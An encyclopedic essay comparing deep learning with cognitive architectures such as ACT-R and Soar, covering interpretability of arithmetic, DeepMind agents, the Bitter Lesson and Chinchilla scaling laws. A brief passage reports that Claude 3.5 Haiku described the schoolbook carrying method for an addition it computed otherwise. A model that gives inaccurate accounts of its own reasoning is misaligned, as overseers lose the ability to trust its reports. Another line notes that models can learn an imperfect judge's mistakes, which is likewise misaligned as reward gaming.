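# Deep learning as a unified model of intelligence, and its relation to cognitive architectures

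## Deep learning, cognitive architectures and the meanings of "unified"

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains many-layered neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers until the output fits data or earns reward. Chatbots, image generators and the strongest game-playing programs all use it. A cognitive architecture is a proposal, usually implemented in software, about the fixed memory systems and processes that make up a mind and how they work together. Two of the best known are ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University mainly to model human behaviour, and Soar, whose developers mainly aim to build general artificial agents. Both fields have attracted people who want a single account of intelligence rather than a separate one for each ability.

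Whether deep learning supplies such an account involves two disputes. The first is about whether trained networks can produce general intelligence, which is an engineering question, and the second is about whether they can explain how the human mind works, which is a scientific one. Success at one goal does not guarantee success at the other. For example, a pocket calculator adds faster than any person but does not explain how people add.

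Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, wrote that deep learning models did not yet "represent a unified model of intelligence". How much this rules out depends on how deep learning models and cognitive architectures work, and on what "unified" means.

### From a neural network to a language model

A neural network performs a long series of arithmetic operations on numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or codes for words. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer's output is the network's answer. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are useless.

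Training repairs this by small steps. A loss function $L$ measures how wrong the output is on a given example. An algorithm called backpropagation then applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers and yields, for every weight $w$, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Gradient descent moves each weight a little way downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

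Here $\eta$ is the step size. Repeating these steps over enormous numbers of examples produces a network that does the task. The programmers choose the network's layout, the data and the loss, but they do not write the rules the network uses to get from input to answer, and often they do not know them. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed.

Most current large models use a layout called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, which is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and updates those vectors layer by layer. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

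$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l$$

Each layer adds two terms to the old vector $h_i^{l-1}$. The term $a_i^l$ comes from attention, which mixes in information from the token itself and the tokens before it, in proportions that depend on their content. The term $m_i^l$ comes from a multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary network that transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

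A language model begins as a transformer that learns to predict the next token of existing text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Because the correct answer is already in the text, nobody has to label it. The model predicts better by learning grammar, then facts, and, wherever the text contains sums, arithmetic. Rosenbloom (2025) observes in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* that, in their purest form, such models are explicitly trained only to predict the next token.

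A pure next-token predictor continues documents, which is different from answering questions, so developers train it further, usually on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and the weight updates make the tokens of the better attempts more probable. The grade can come from a reward model (a second network that scores how desirable an answer is) or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training adjusts the weights in much the same way throughout, but the quantity it pushes up or down changes.

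### Newell's complaint

Cognitive architectures came out of dissatisfaction with experimental psychology. At a symposium in the early 1970s, the organisers asked Allen Newell, a pioneer of both artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, to comment on a set of papers he admired. In his reply, *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, from the moon illusion to the recency effect in recall, and 24 either-or questions that drove the experiments, such as serial or parallel processing, nature or nurture, and one memory or two. He imagined thirty more years of equally good work, with another hundred phenomena and another forty oppositions, and could not see how the results would fit together. In his view, the oppositions were never settled and matters only grew "muddier and muddier".

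He thought the problem was that people can do the same task by quite different methods, so an average over subjects may describe a method nobody used. Theories of the time did little to limit which methods were possible because they left out the control structure, which determines which mental operation runs next. Atkinson and Shiffrin's model of memory specified the memory stores in quantitative detail, but each new task required a new account of how the subject used them. As long as theories lacked a control structure, a theorist could always invent another method that fitted the data.

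Newell proposed three remedies, which were not mutually exclusive. Psychologists could build complete processing models, programs that carry out the experimental task. They could take one complex task, such as chess, and explain all of it. Or they could keep their many small tasks and build a single system that performs them all, including taking in the instructions. The only candidate he knew of for the missing control structure was the production system, a collection of if-then rules that fire when their conditions match the current contents of memory.

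In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell turned the complaint into a research programme. The book also listed criteria for judging the results, which Anderson and his colleague Christian Lebiere later restated as twelve criteria. *Anatomy of a Task* quotes Newell's definition of the goal, a "single set of mechanisms for all of cognitive behavior". He planned to pursue this goal through cognitive architectures. Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, compares a cognitive architecture to the architecture of a building, which covers the floors, rooms and doors but not the furniture. Similarly, a cognitive architecture includes the memory stores and the form in which they hold things, but not what they hold at a given moment.

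### Adding three and four

A small addition task illustrates this. ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of buffers, each of which holds one structured item, called a chunk. Its declarative memory holds facts, and its procedural memory holds production rules. The *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial* (2011) includes the fact needed for the task as a chunk of the type "addition-fact" with three slots, in which the first addend is three, the second is four and the sum is seven.

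Suppose perception has already encoded the problem, so the goal buffer in working memory holds a chunk with "three", "four" and an empty slot for the answer. A simple model could then run as follows.

1. The rules in procedural memory are compared in parallel with the buffers, and one matches: if the goal is to add two numbers and the answer is missing, then request an addition fact with those two numbers. The rule contains variables where the numbers go, so it would serve equally well for two and five.
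2. Declarative memory finds the matching chunk and places a copy in the retrieval buffer. How quickly this happens, and whether it happens at all, depends on the chunk's activation, a number that reflects how recently and how often the fact has been useful.
3. A second rule now matches the goal buffer and the retrieval buffer together. It copies "seven" into the empty slot, and a further rule can send a command to the motor module to type or speak the answer.

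In the tutorial's demonstration model, which counts from two to four, each rule takes 50 milliseconds of simulated time to fire and each retrieval takes another 50. At those speeds, the sum would take about 150 milliseconds, not counting reading and typing.

For ACT-R, the time a person takes to add 4 and 3 matters more than the answer. Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, recorded how long college students spent on each symbol of equations such as $x + 4 + 3 = 13$. They took about 500 milliseconds on the second plus sign and about 550 on the 3 that follows it. In his model, each of those symbols takes two rule firings, and the 3 also requires retrieving the fact that 4 + 3 = 7.

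Soar would handle the sum with the same three memories, arranged a little differently. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, explains that Soar's working memory has no fixed size and that Soar acts through operators, each a set of rules that propose, evaluate and apply one step. When no operator can be selected or applied, Soar registers an impasse and opens a substate in which the agent can reason about the obstacle. A Soar agent that lacked the fact 3 + 4 = 7 could use the substate to count up from three.

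Now give a language model the text "3 + 4 =". Kantamneni and Tegmark took apart three mid-sized models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, to see how they add whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% of the 10,000 possible sums right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%. In all three, the vector for a number $a$ contains a pattern that is well described by a short list of functions:

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

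with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. One component grows in a straight line with the number while the others go round in circles, which makes the whole a kind of helix. The circle of period 10 works like a clock face for the last digit. Three sits at 108 degrees and four at 144. Add the angles and the hand points to 252 degrees, which is where seven sits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how GPT-J adds two numbers. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carries the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The perceptrons of layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into a higher score for the right answer. To check that the model uses the helices, the researchers ran it on a different sum, swapped in the original number's vector or an approximation of it, and measured how far the score of the original answer rose. The original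 vector raised the score by 8.34 points, a nine-term helix fitted to that vector by 7.21, and a standard statistical summary of the same size by 6.13.

That is good evidence for addition, but the helix did worse than the statistical summary on whole-number division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on a simple equation, so it does not fully describe how these models represent numbers. A rival explanation of arithmetic in language models is that particular neurons implement a collection of heuristics rather than a single algorithm. The measurements also average over many sums, so they cannot rule out a memorised shortcut for one as common as 3 + 4.

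In a related finding, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two pathways. One computes the rough size of the answer, the other works out the last digit, and the two then combine. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. ACT-R has no such gap between computation and explanation, because the software prints a trace of every rule and retrieval as it happens.

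The tradeoff for that transparency is narrowness. The counting model follows rules that someone wrote, and it can only count. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds using a procedure that nobody wrote, and the same weights also produce text in dozens of languages.

### Architecture, variable content and system

A fair comparison of deep learning and cognitive architectures requires Rosenbloom's distinction between architecture and variable content. The architecture is the fixed part, made up of memories, decision procedures and learning mechanisms. Variable content is the knowledge, skills or parameter values added to it. Together they form a system, and neither does much alone. Rosenbloom illustrates this with Newton's law of gravitation, $F = G m_1 m_2 / r^2$, in which the equation is the architecture and the masses and the distance are variable content. Without values for them, the law still implies that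 larger masses attract more strongly, but it gives no particular force.

In ACT-R the buffers and the matching process belong to the architecture, while the chunk for 3 + 4 = 7 and the rules that use it are variable content. In a language model the transformer layout and the training procedure are the architecture, and the weights are variable content. (Deep learning researchers generally use "architecture" for the network layout alone, which causes some confusion between the fields.)

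A cognitive architecture puts a great deal into the fixed part, and its users often add modest amounts of content by hand. The transformer's fixed part fits into a few equations, and nearly everything that makes a language model interesting, including its way of adding, is in the weights. What is true of the fixed part can therefore be false of the content, and vice versa. For example, Rosenbloom says that neural architectures are easier than most cognitive architectures to state as general principles, but that they are harder to understand once the content is in place, because rules and facts are more intelligible than masses of parameter values.

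### The Common Model of Cognition

If Newell's programme was working, independently developed architectures should have converged. In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom argued that they had, and outlined the consensus as the Standard Model of the Mind, based on ACT-R, Soar and a third architecture called Sigma. It is now called the Common Model of Cognition. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2025) summarises the model as having five modules: working memory, procedural memory, declarative memory, perception and motor control. Working memory connects the other four, and perception and motor control are also linked directly. Procedural memory can examine and change anything in working memory, while declarative memory can access only its own buffer there. Both long-term memories learn, the procedural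 one by reinforcement and by composing new rules from old ones, and the declarative one by storing new structures and adjusting the numbers attached to them.

Sixteen assumptions describe how the parts operate. Much happens in parallel within and between modules, but behaviour is sequential. A cognitive cycle drives it, making one decision about every 50 milliseconds in humans. Complex activities such as planning come from long runs of these cycles, and the model has no planning module. The model is deliberately incomplete. It contains only what its proponents agree is necessary, and they have not reached a consensus on emotion or metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking).

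Critics doubted the convergence from early on. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, questioned the standards of evidence behind it, and *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) objected to the comparison with particle physics, whose standard model has symmetry laws that make it predictive. ACT-R and Soar also share ancestry, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independently developed architectures would be. By Anderson's own account, ACT-R's ancestor borrowed its production rules from Newell, and Soar came directly out of Newell's group.

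Brain data offer a test that does not depend on who taught whom. Andrea Stocco and colleagues published one in 2021, using scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of images of healthy young adults. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, describe the method. Each module of the Common Model stands for a large brain region: working memory for the prefrontal cortex, procedural memory for the basal ganglia, long-term memory for the temporal lobe, and so on. A technique called dynamic causal modelling then describes the activity $y$ of the regions by

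$$\frac{dy}{dt} = Ay + Cx$$

where $x$ is the outside input, $C$ says which regions the input drives, and $A$ says which regions drive which others. A theory of the architecture amounts to a claim about which entries of $A$ are present. The researchers compared the Common Model's pattern of connections with alternatives from neuroscience that had the same regions and different wiring. In some of these, all traffic passes through one hub. In others, signals climb a hierarchy from perception to action. The tasks included working memory, language, mathematics, decision-making, emotion recognition and social inference, and the Common Model fitted better than its rivals across them.

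Sibert and colleagues repeated the comparison on 168 people at rest in the scanner. They let outside inputs drive every region directly, so that the data could be explained without a network structure if none was needed. The Common Model still outperformed six rivals.

These are successes for a theory that nobody designed as a map of the brain, but they are coarse. The Common Model is close to a hub design centred on the prefrontal cortex, with a direct link between perception and action added, so its margin over its nearest rival depends on a small difference in wiring. The method also ranks only the candidates it is given, so it cannot discover a better one. Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021), in *Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data*, partly addressed this limitation by deriving a network from the task data without starting from a candidate, and found that it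 shared many connections with the Common Model. No program performed any task in these studies, so they support a claim about how the parts of a human mind connect but leave open whether a machine with those parts would be intelligent.

### Five meanings of "unified"

People who say that a theory or a technology is unified, or that it is not, may have any of five things in mind.

| What there is one of | What would have to be true | A case in point |
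|---|---|---|
| Network design | The same layout of layers serves very different tasks | The transformer, for text, images and sound |
| Learning method | The same procedure produces each ability | Gradient descent, for game-playing and for language |
| Trained system | One set of weights, or one body of knowledge, performs many tasks | A language model that adds and translates |
| Complete agent | Perception, memory, choice, action and learning work together in one running whole | The aim of Soar |
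| Explanatory theory | One set of mechanisms accounts for human behaviour, with its timing and its errors | The aim of ACT-R |

Systems can share a learning method and still be separate specialists. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, learned by gradient descent, as language models do. Yet as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* notes, it could do little besides play Go.

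Cognitive architectures have had the opposite problem. ACT-R offers a single explanatory theory, but its users have mostly built and tested a separate model for each experiment, all on the same fixed architecture. Rosenbloom cites exceptions, including "cognitive supermodels", in which one system accounts for behaviour in several domains, but concedes that neither cognitive nor neural theories have been very good at producing single systems that closely match their subject across a broad range. The third remedy Newell proposed in 1973 was such a system, one that performs all the tasks and explains how people do them.

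Finally, a complete agent need not be uniform inside. A robot could use one network for vision, another for speech and a hand-written planner, and still perceive, remember and act as a whole.

### The survey that left deep learning out

Kotseruba and Tsotsos, computer scientists at York University in Toronto, released their survey as a preprint in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2018. They wanted it to be broad because earlier reviews kept covering the same dozen famous projects. From 17 surveys and catalogues they collected 195 architectures, out of perhaps 300, and narrowed them to 84, of which 49 were still active. They also gathered more than 900 practical projects that used these architectures.

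For a project to qualify, its developers had to describe it as a cognitive, robotic or agent architecture. It needed an existing implementation, though not necessarily an open one, and mechanisms for perception, attention, action selection, memory and learning. It also needed several peer-reviewed papers and practical applications beyond simple illustrations. The two authors relaxed some of these conditions for the newest projects.

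Kotseruba and Tsotsos considered deep learning because DeepMind was by then claiming that it could solve AI, and Facebook's AI laboratory was working in the same direction. They credited DeepMind with progress on language understanding, perception and general learning, and noted that a Facebook team had published a roadmap towards intelligent machines that began with communication and learning. But they found cognitive abilities only in particular models and limited domains. They left deep learning techniques out because these served mainly practical problems and did not form "a unified framework".

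The survey's verdict was not an objection to neural networks in general, since the survey has a whole category of "emergent" architectures, many of them biologically inspired networks. It also includes projects with narrow purposes, such as one architecture for the visual inspection of surfaces and another for understanding and composing music. Deep learning lacked a design that put perception, memory, action and learning together, which is the complete-agent sense of "unified". In 2016 it also lacked a single trained system of any great breadth. It did already have a common learning method, which the verdict does not address.

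In one respect, the survey was more generous to the architectures than to DeepMind, whose models it counted separately. For each architecture, it listed every ability shown by any agent built with it, because the publications often did not make clear whether an ability belonged to the architecture or to one agent. For example, Rosie, an agent built in Soar, has a perceptual system for physical sensors, but Soar itself does not. An architecture could therefore look broad because of abilities from several programs that never ran together.

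The exclusion came with a forecast that deep learning methods "will likely play some role" in future cognitive architectures, given how widely other parts of AI already used them. This wording makes the network one component of a larger architecture and leaves out the reverse arrangement, in which engineers add memory and tools around a central trained network.

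## The view that deep learning at sufficient scale is enough

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. In a talk that IBTimes UK reported, he said its mission was to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else", using general-purpose learning machines. The company had been pursuing this mission for six years when Kotseruba and Tsotsos left deep learning out of their survey.

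That ambition rests on the view that nobody needs to design the memory systems and decision procedures of a mind. It holds that a general learning method will find whatever internal machinery its tasks demand, given a large enough network and enough data and computation. Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, wrote that researchers should supply only the "meta-methods" by which a machine can discover the world's complexity for itself. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the same point about language in a 2018 lecture. He said that the best systems begin with "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever" and end up with a great deal of it, none of which "was put in by people" (quoted by Robert Wright in a book excerpt in Fortune, 2026). Nando de Freitas of DeepMind wrote on Twitter in May 2022, "The Game is Over!", and said that what remained was to make the models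 bigger, safer and more efficient, with better memory and more kinds of data. He thought that solving those problems of scale would deliver artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks.

These claims concern engineering and leave open how the human mind works.

### From one algorithm to one set of weights

De Freitas was reacting to the third of three DeepMind systems that took the company from a shared learning method to a shared set of weights. The first played video games. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on seven games for the Atari 2600 console, using only the screen image, the score and the list of possible actions. The network took in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and put out one number for each action. That number, $Q(s,a)$, estimates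 how much reward the player will collect from situation $s$ onwards by taking action $a$ and playing well afterwards. The correct values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the situation that follows, $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over what might happen next in the game. The equation makes it possible to train the network without anyone labeling the correct moves. The network's estimate before a move should equal the reward it receives plus its discounted best estimate after the move. The loss is the squared difference between the two, and gradient descent reduces it.

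At first the program moved at random, and over the first million frames it cut the share of random moves to a tenth. It stored recent experience and trained on random samples from it, because successive frames are too similar for it to learn much from them. The researchers used the same network layout, algorithm and settings for every game, except that the program chose an action on every third frame in Space Invaders and on every fourth in the others. Choosing on every fourth frame would have made the blinking lasers in Space Invaders invisible to it. The networks beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

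Each game had its own network, though. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well. The Atari player was therefore a set of separate specialists, unified only by their network design and learning method.

AlphaZero extended this to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes its network, which takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses both to explore possible continuations, and usually picks a better move than the network would alone. Training uses no human games. It moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices, and its estimates towards the results of games the program plays against itself. AlphaZero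 examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, and in a hundred-game match it won 28 and drew the rest.

AlphaZero had separate weights for each game. Its programmers also supplied the rules of each game and the search procedure, so it relied on more than a network. It therefore had more fixed machinery for planning than the Common Model of Cognition, which has no planning module.

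In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a single transformer, Gato, on 604 tasks. They turned words, image patches, button presses and robot joint movements into tokens in a single sequence, and trained Gato to predict the next token, much as a language model does. The same weights could play Atari games, caption images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 of the tasks, Gato reached at least half of an expert's score, on a scale where random play scores zero.

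This made Gato a unified trained system, unlike its two predecessors. It learned most of its game and control skills from recordings of specialist agents, each trained on its own task by reinforcement learning. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet benefit fully from the shared framework, though its designers expected larger gains with more scale. A single network can hold many skills without those skills helping one another. Gato was also not a complete agent in the sense that Soar aims to be. It perceived and acted, but it could take in only about a thousand tokens at a time, its weights stayed fixed after training, and it kept no lasting memory of what it had done.

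### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), published three years before Gato, describes a pattern across seventy years of AI research, which is harder to attribute to luck than the success of three systems from one laboratory. The pattern is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation falls exponentially, but researchers plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, so they try to improve programs by building in human knowledge of the subject. This works for the length of a research project, but over a slightly longer period much more computation becomes available, and programs built this way are poorly suited to using it.

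Sutton gives four cases. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with learning by self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-made detectors of edges and shapes with networks that learn their own. Sutton wants people to stop building in such things as "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". This criticism clearly applies to cognitive architectures, since their designers try to build in how thinking works.

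The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that convolutional networks, the kind that transformed computer vision, owe their success partly to human design. Their first layers apply the same small filters across the whole picture because their designers knew that an object can appear anywhere in it. A network that had to learn this would need far more computation. On Brooks's account, people still supply knowledge, but they now build it into the network's layout instead of hand-designed features.

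DeepMind's Atari player used a convolutional network. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) tested how much the network's layout contributed. They encoded its main assumptions as a fixed set of features, for example that what matters is where things on the screen are relative to each other and how they have just moved. A simple linear learner using these features, with no deep network, performed about as well as DeepMind's system. Much of what the deep network seemed to discover could therefore have been supplied by a few good assumptions.

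Sutton's essay leaves room for this, since it lists convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" among the things that modern vision systems do use. Liang's features were also generic, with one list serving every game, so they are a long way from a hand-written theory of Space Invaders. And the transformer, which replaced convolutional networks in much of the field, assumes less about its input than they do. That leaves a disagreement about quantity, and the history cannot settle it. Chess, Go, speech and vision all have clear measures of success and either plentiful data or a simulator that produces it. They are the places where one would expect learning at scale to win first, which makes them weak evidence about the places where it has not yet been tried. (Sutton himself does not think that enlarging language models is what the lesson recommends, and he has proposed an agent design of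 his own.)

### What a scaling law predicts

"More computation helps" is a loose claim. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind made it precise for language models. They trained more than 400 transformers, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text, and fitted the results with a formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

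- $L$ is the average next-token loss on text, measured with natural logarithms.
- $N$ is the number of parameters, which for practical purposes means weights.
- $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data.
- $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain with an infinite model and infinite data because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- $A$ and $\alpha$ set the size of the penalty for having a finite model and how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
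- $B$ and $\beta$ do the same for having finite data.

The constants that Hoffmann's team published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published plot and refitted the formula. The precision reported for the original fit would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original lead authors traced the problem to averaging the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too soon. Rounding the exponents for publication added to the error. The corrected constants are $E = 1.8172$ for the irreducible loss, $A = 482.01$ and $\alpha = 0.3478$ for the size of the model, and $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$ for the data.

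Hoffmann's team built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to test their findings. They trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.3658}} \approx 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 \approx 1.974$$

Training a model ten times larger on ten times the text would take about a hundred times the computation. The two penalties would fall to 0.037 and 0.032, and the loss to about 1.886. This would cut the avoidable part of the loss by more than half, but the total by only about 4%. The (geometric) average probability assigned to the correct next token would be 15.2%, compared with 13.9% for Chinchilla and 16.2% for a perfect model.

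Some of the fitted values are uncertain. The standard error on $E$ is 0.03, and the one on $B$ is 1,293, more than half of $B$. The practical advice is more robust. Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, a developer with more computation should increase model size and data in proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that this ratio holds under three different ways of counting the parameters. An earlier law, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, favoured using most of the extra computation to increase model size. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces the difference mainly to Kaplan's team having studied smaller models and left some of the parameters out of the count. Scaling laws are fitted to data, and this one, fitted to small models, was a poor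 guide to training large ones.

A deeper objection is that the formula predicts loss, not abilities such as solving an equation or keeping to a plan. Jason Wei and colleagues reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that performance on some tasks, such as arithmetic with several digits, stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply, with no corresponding sign in the loss. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in response in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly from 80% to 95%, the chance of a correct answer rises from $0.8^{10}$, about 11%, to $0.95^{10}$, about 60%.

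That reply explains how a 4% improvement in loss could matter a great deal, but developers still cannot use the loss to predict what the larger model will be able to do. They have to build it and test it.

Under the formula, data also limits scaling. The larger model in the example needs 14 trillion tokens. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that all usable public text written by people amounts to around 300 trillion tokens, and that on current trends developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. Supporters of scaling answer that text written by people is only one source of data. AlphaZero, for example, generated all the games it trained on. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) cites David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Sutton as arguing that the next advances need "data that is generated by the agent interacting with its environment". Such data never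 runs out, but it is useful only if good results can be distinguished from bad ones, which reinforcement learning does with a reward.

### Whether reward is enough

Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton stated this part of the view most ambitiously in their 2021 paper *Reward is enough*. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving an agent's goal of maximising reward in its environment. One of their examples is a squirrel whose reward is food. To do well, it must recognise nuts, control its body, remember where it buried its stores, plan for winter and deal with other squirrels that might steal from it. Nobody has to specify perception, memory, planning and social intelligence as separate goals, because each helps the agent gain reward in a rich enough environment. If the hypothesis is right, the modules in a cognitive architecture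 correspond to abilities that a learner would acquire without having them built in.

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected that a single number poorly represents conflicting aims, such as speed and safety, especially when their relative importance may change. A defender can reply that a single number can combine several aims by weighting them, though somebody has to choose the weights.

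A more basic gap in the hypothesis is that a reward defines success without providing a way to learn to achieve it. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the score is a good measure of success, but earning any points takes a long series of correct moves. A program that starts by moving at random almost never gets a reward to learn from, so the Atari player made almost no progress.

DeepMind did solve this with Agent57 (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), the first program to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. It learned a family of strategies, from very exploratory to purely score-seeking, with a separate mechanism to choose among them, and it earned bonus rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. Supporters can cite this as an eventual success for reinforcement learning, though critics can reply that it took seven years of people designing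 better ways to explore. *Reward is enough* does not really contest the critics' point, since it offers no guarantee about how quickly an agent would learn.

Language models gave reinforcement learning a much better starting point. A model trained on a great deal of mathematics will sometimes solve a hard problem by chance, and that success can then be rewarded. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model it trained further by rewarding correct final answers and a required format, without showing it any worked reasoning. During this training, the model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its chains of reasoning grew much longer.

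Yang Yue and colleagues questioned what reinforcement learning adds. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With enough attempts, the original models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training made good solutions more frequent without creating new ones. It is a serious finding about the models of early 2025, but a correct answer that turns up once in several hundred attempts is of little use to someone who cannot pick it out. Later results are also hard to explain as solutions the models could already produce. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carried a million-dollar prize,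 though formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

A narrower worry, that the gains from letting models reason for longer may not extend beyond tasks with checkable answers, has held up better. A July 2025 Brookings article observed that these gains had come in science, mathematics, logic and coding, where the answers are clear and a program can check them. No comparable automatic check exists for good teaching or wise policy, and a model trained to satisfy an imperfect judge may learn the judge's mistakes. The article also described progress as slowing, based on disappointing results from larger training runs in 2024, but that description is now out of date.

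### What laboratory leaders and researchers expected

The people who run the laboratories mostly continued to believe in scaling, though they disagreed about whether anything else was needed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, returns diminish, because each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI systems get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computation and training tasks. Hassabis said in December 2025 that scaling current systems would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it, but he thought one or two further breakthroughs would probably be necessary. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI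 and later left to start his own company, said in November 2025 that the age of scaling was ending and the field was returning to an age of research.

Researchers outside the companies were much more doubtful. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field, and 76% of those who answered thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). The survey had 475 participants. About a fifth were students, just over half were in North America, and 67% were mainly affiliated with a university and 19% with a corporate laboratory. The 76% may describe a smaller group than 475, because participants chose which themes to answer. Only 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8%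 thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* presented the survey question as one about adding computing power and data to current models, but the question's phrase "current AI approaches" is broader. It is unclear whether a respondent in early 2025 would have included reinforcement learning on reasoning, which was then just beginning. The article also quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI report. He called the vast investment in scaling "misplaced" because it had not been accompanied by a comparable effort to understand the systems. This criticism of priorities would stand even if scaling worked.

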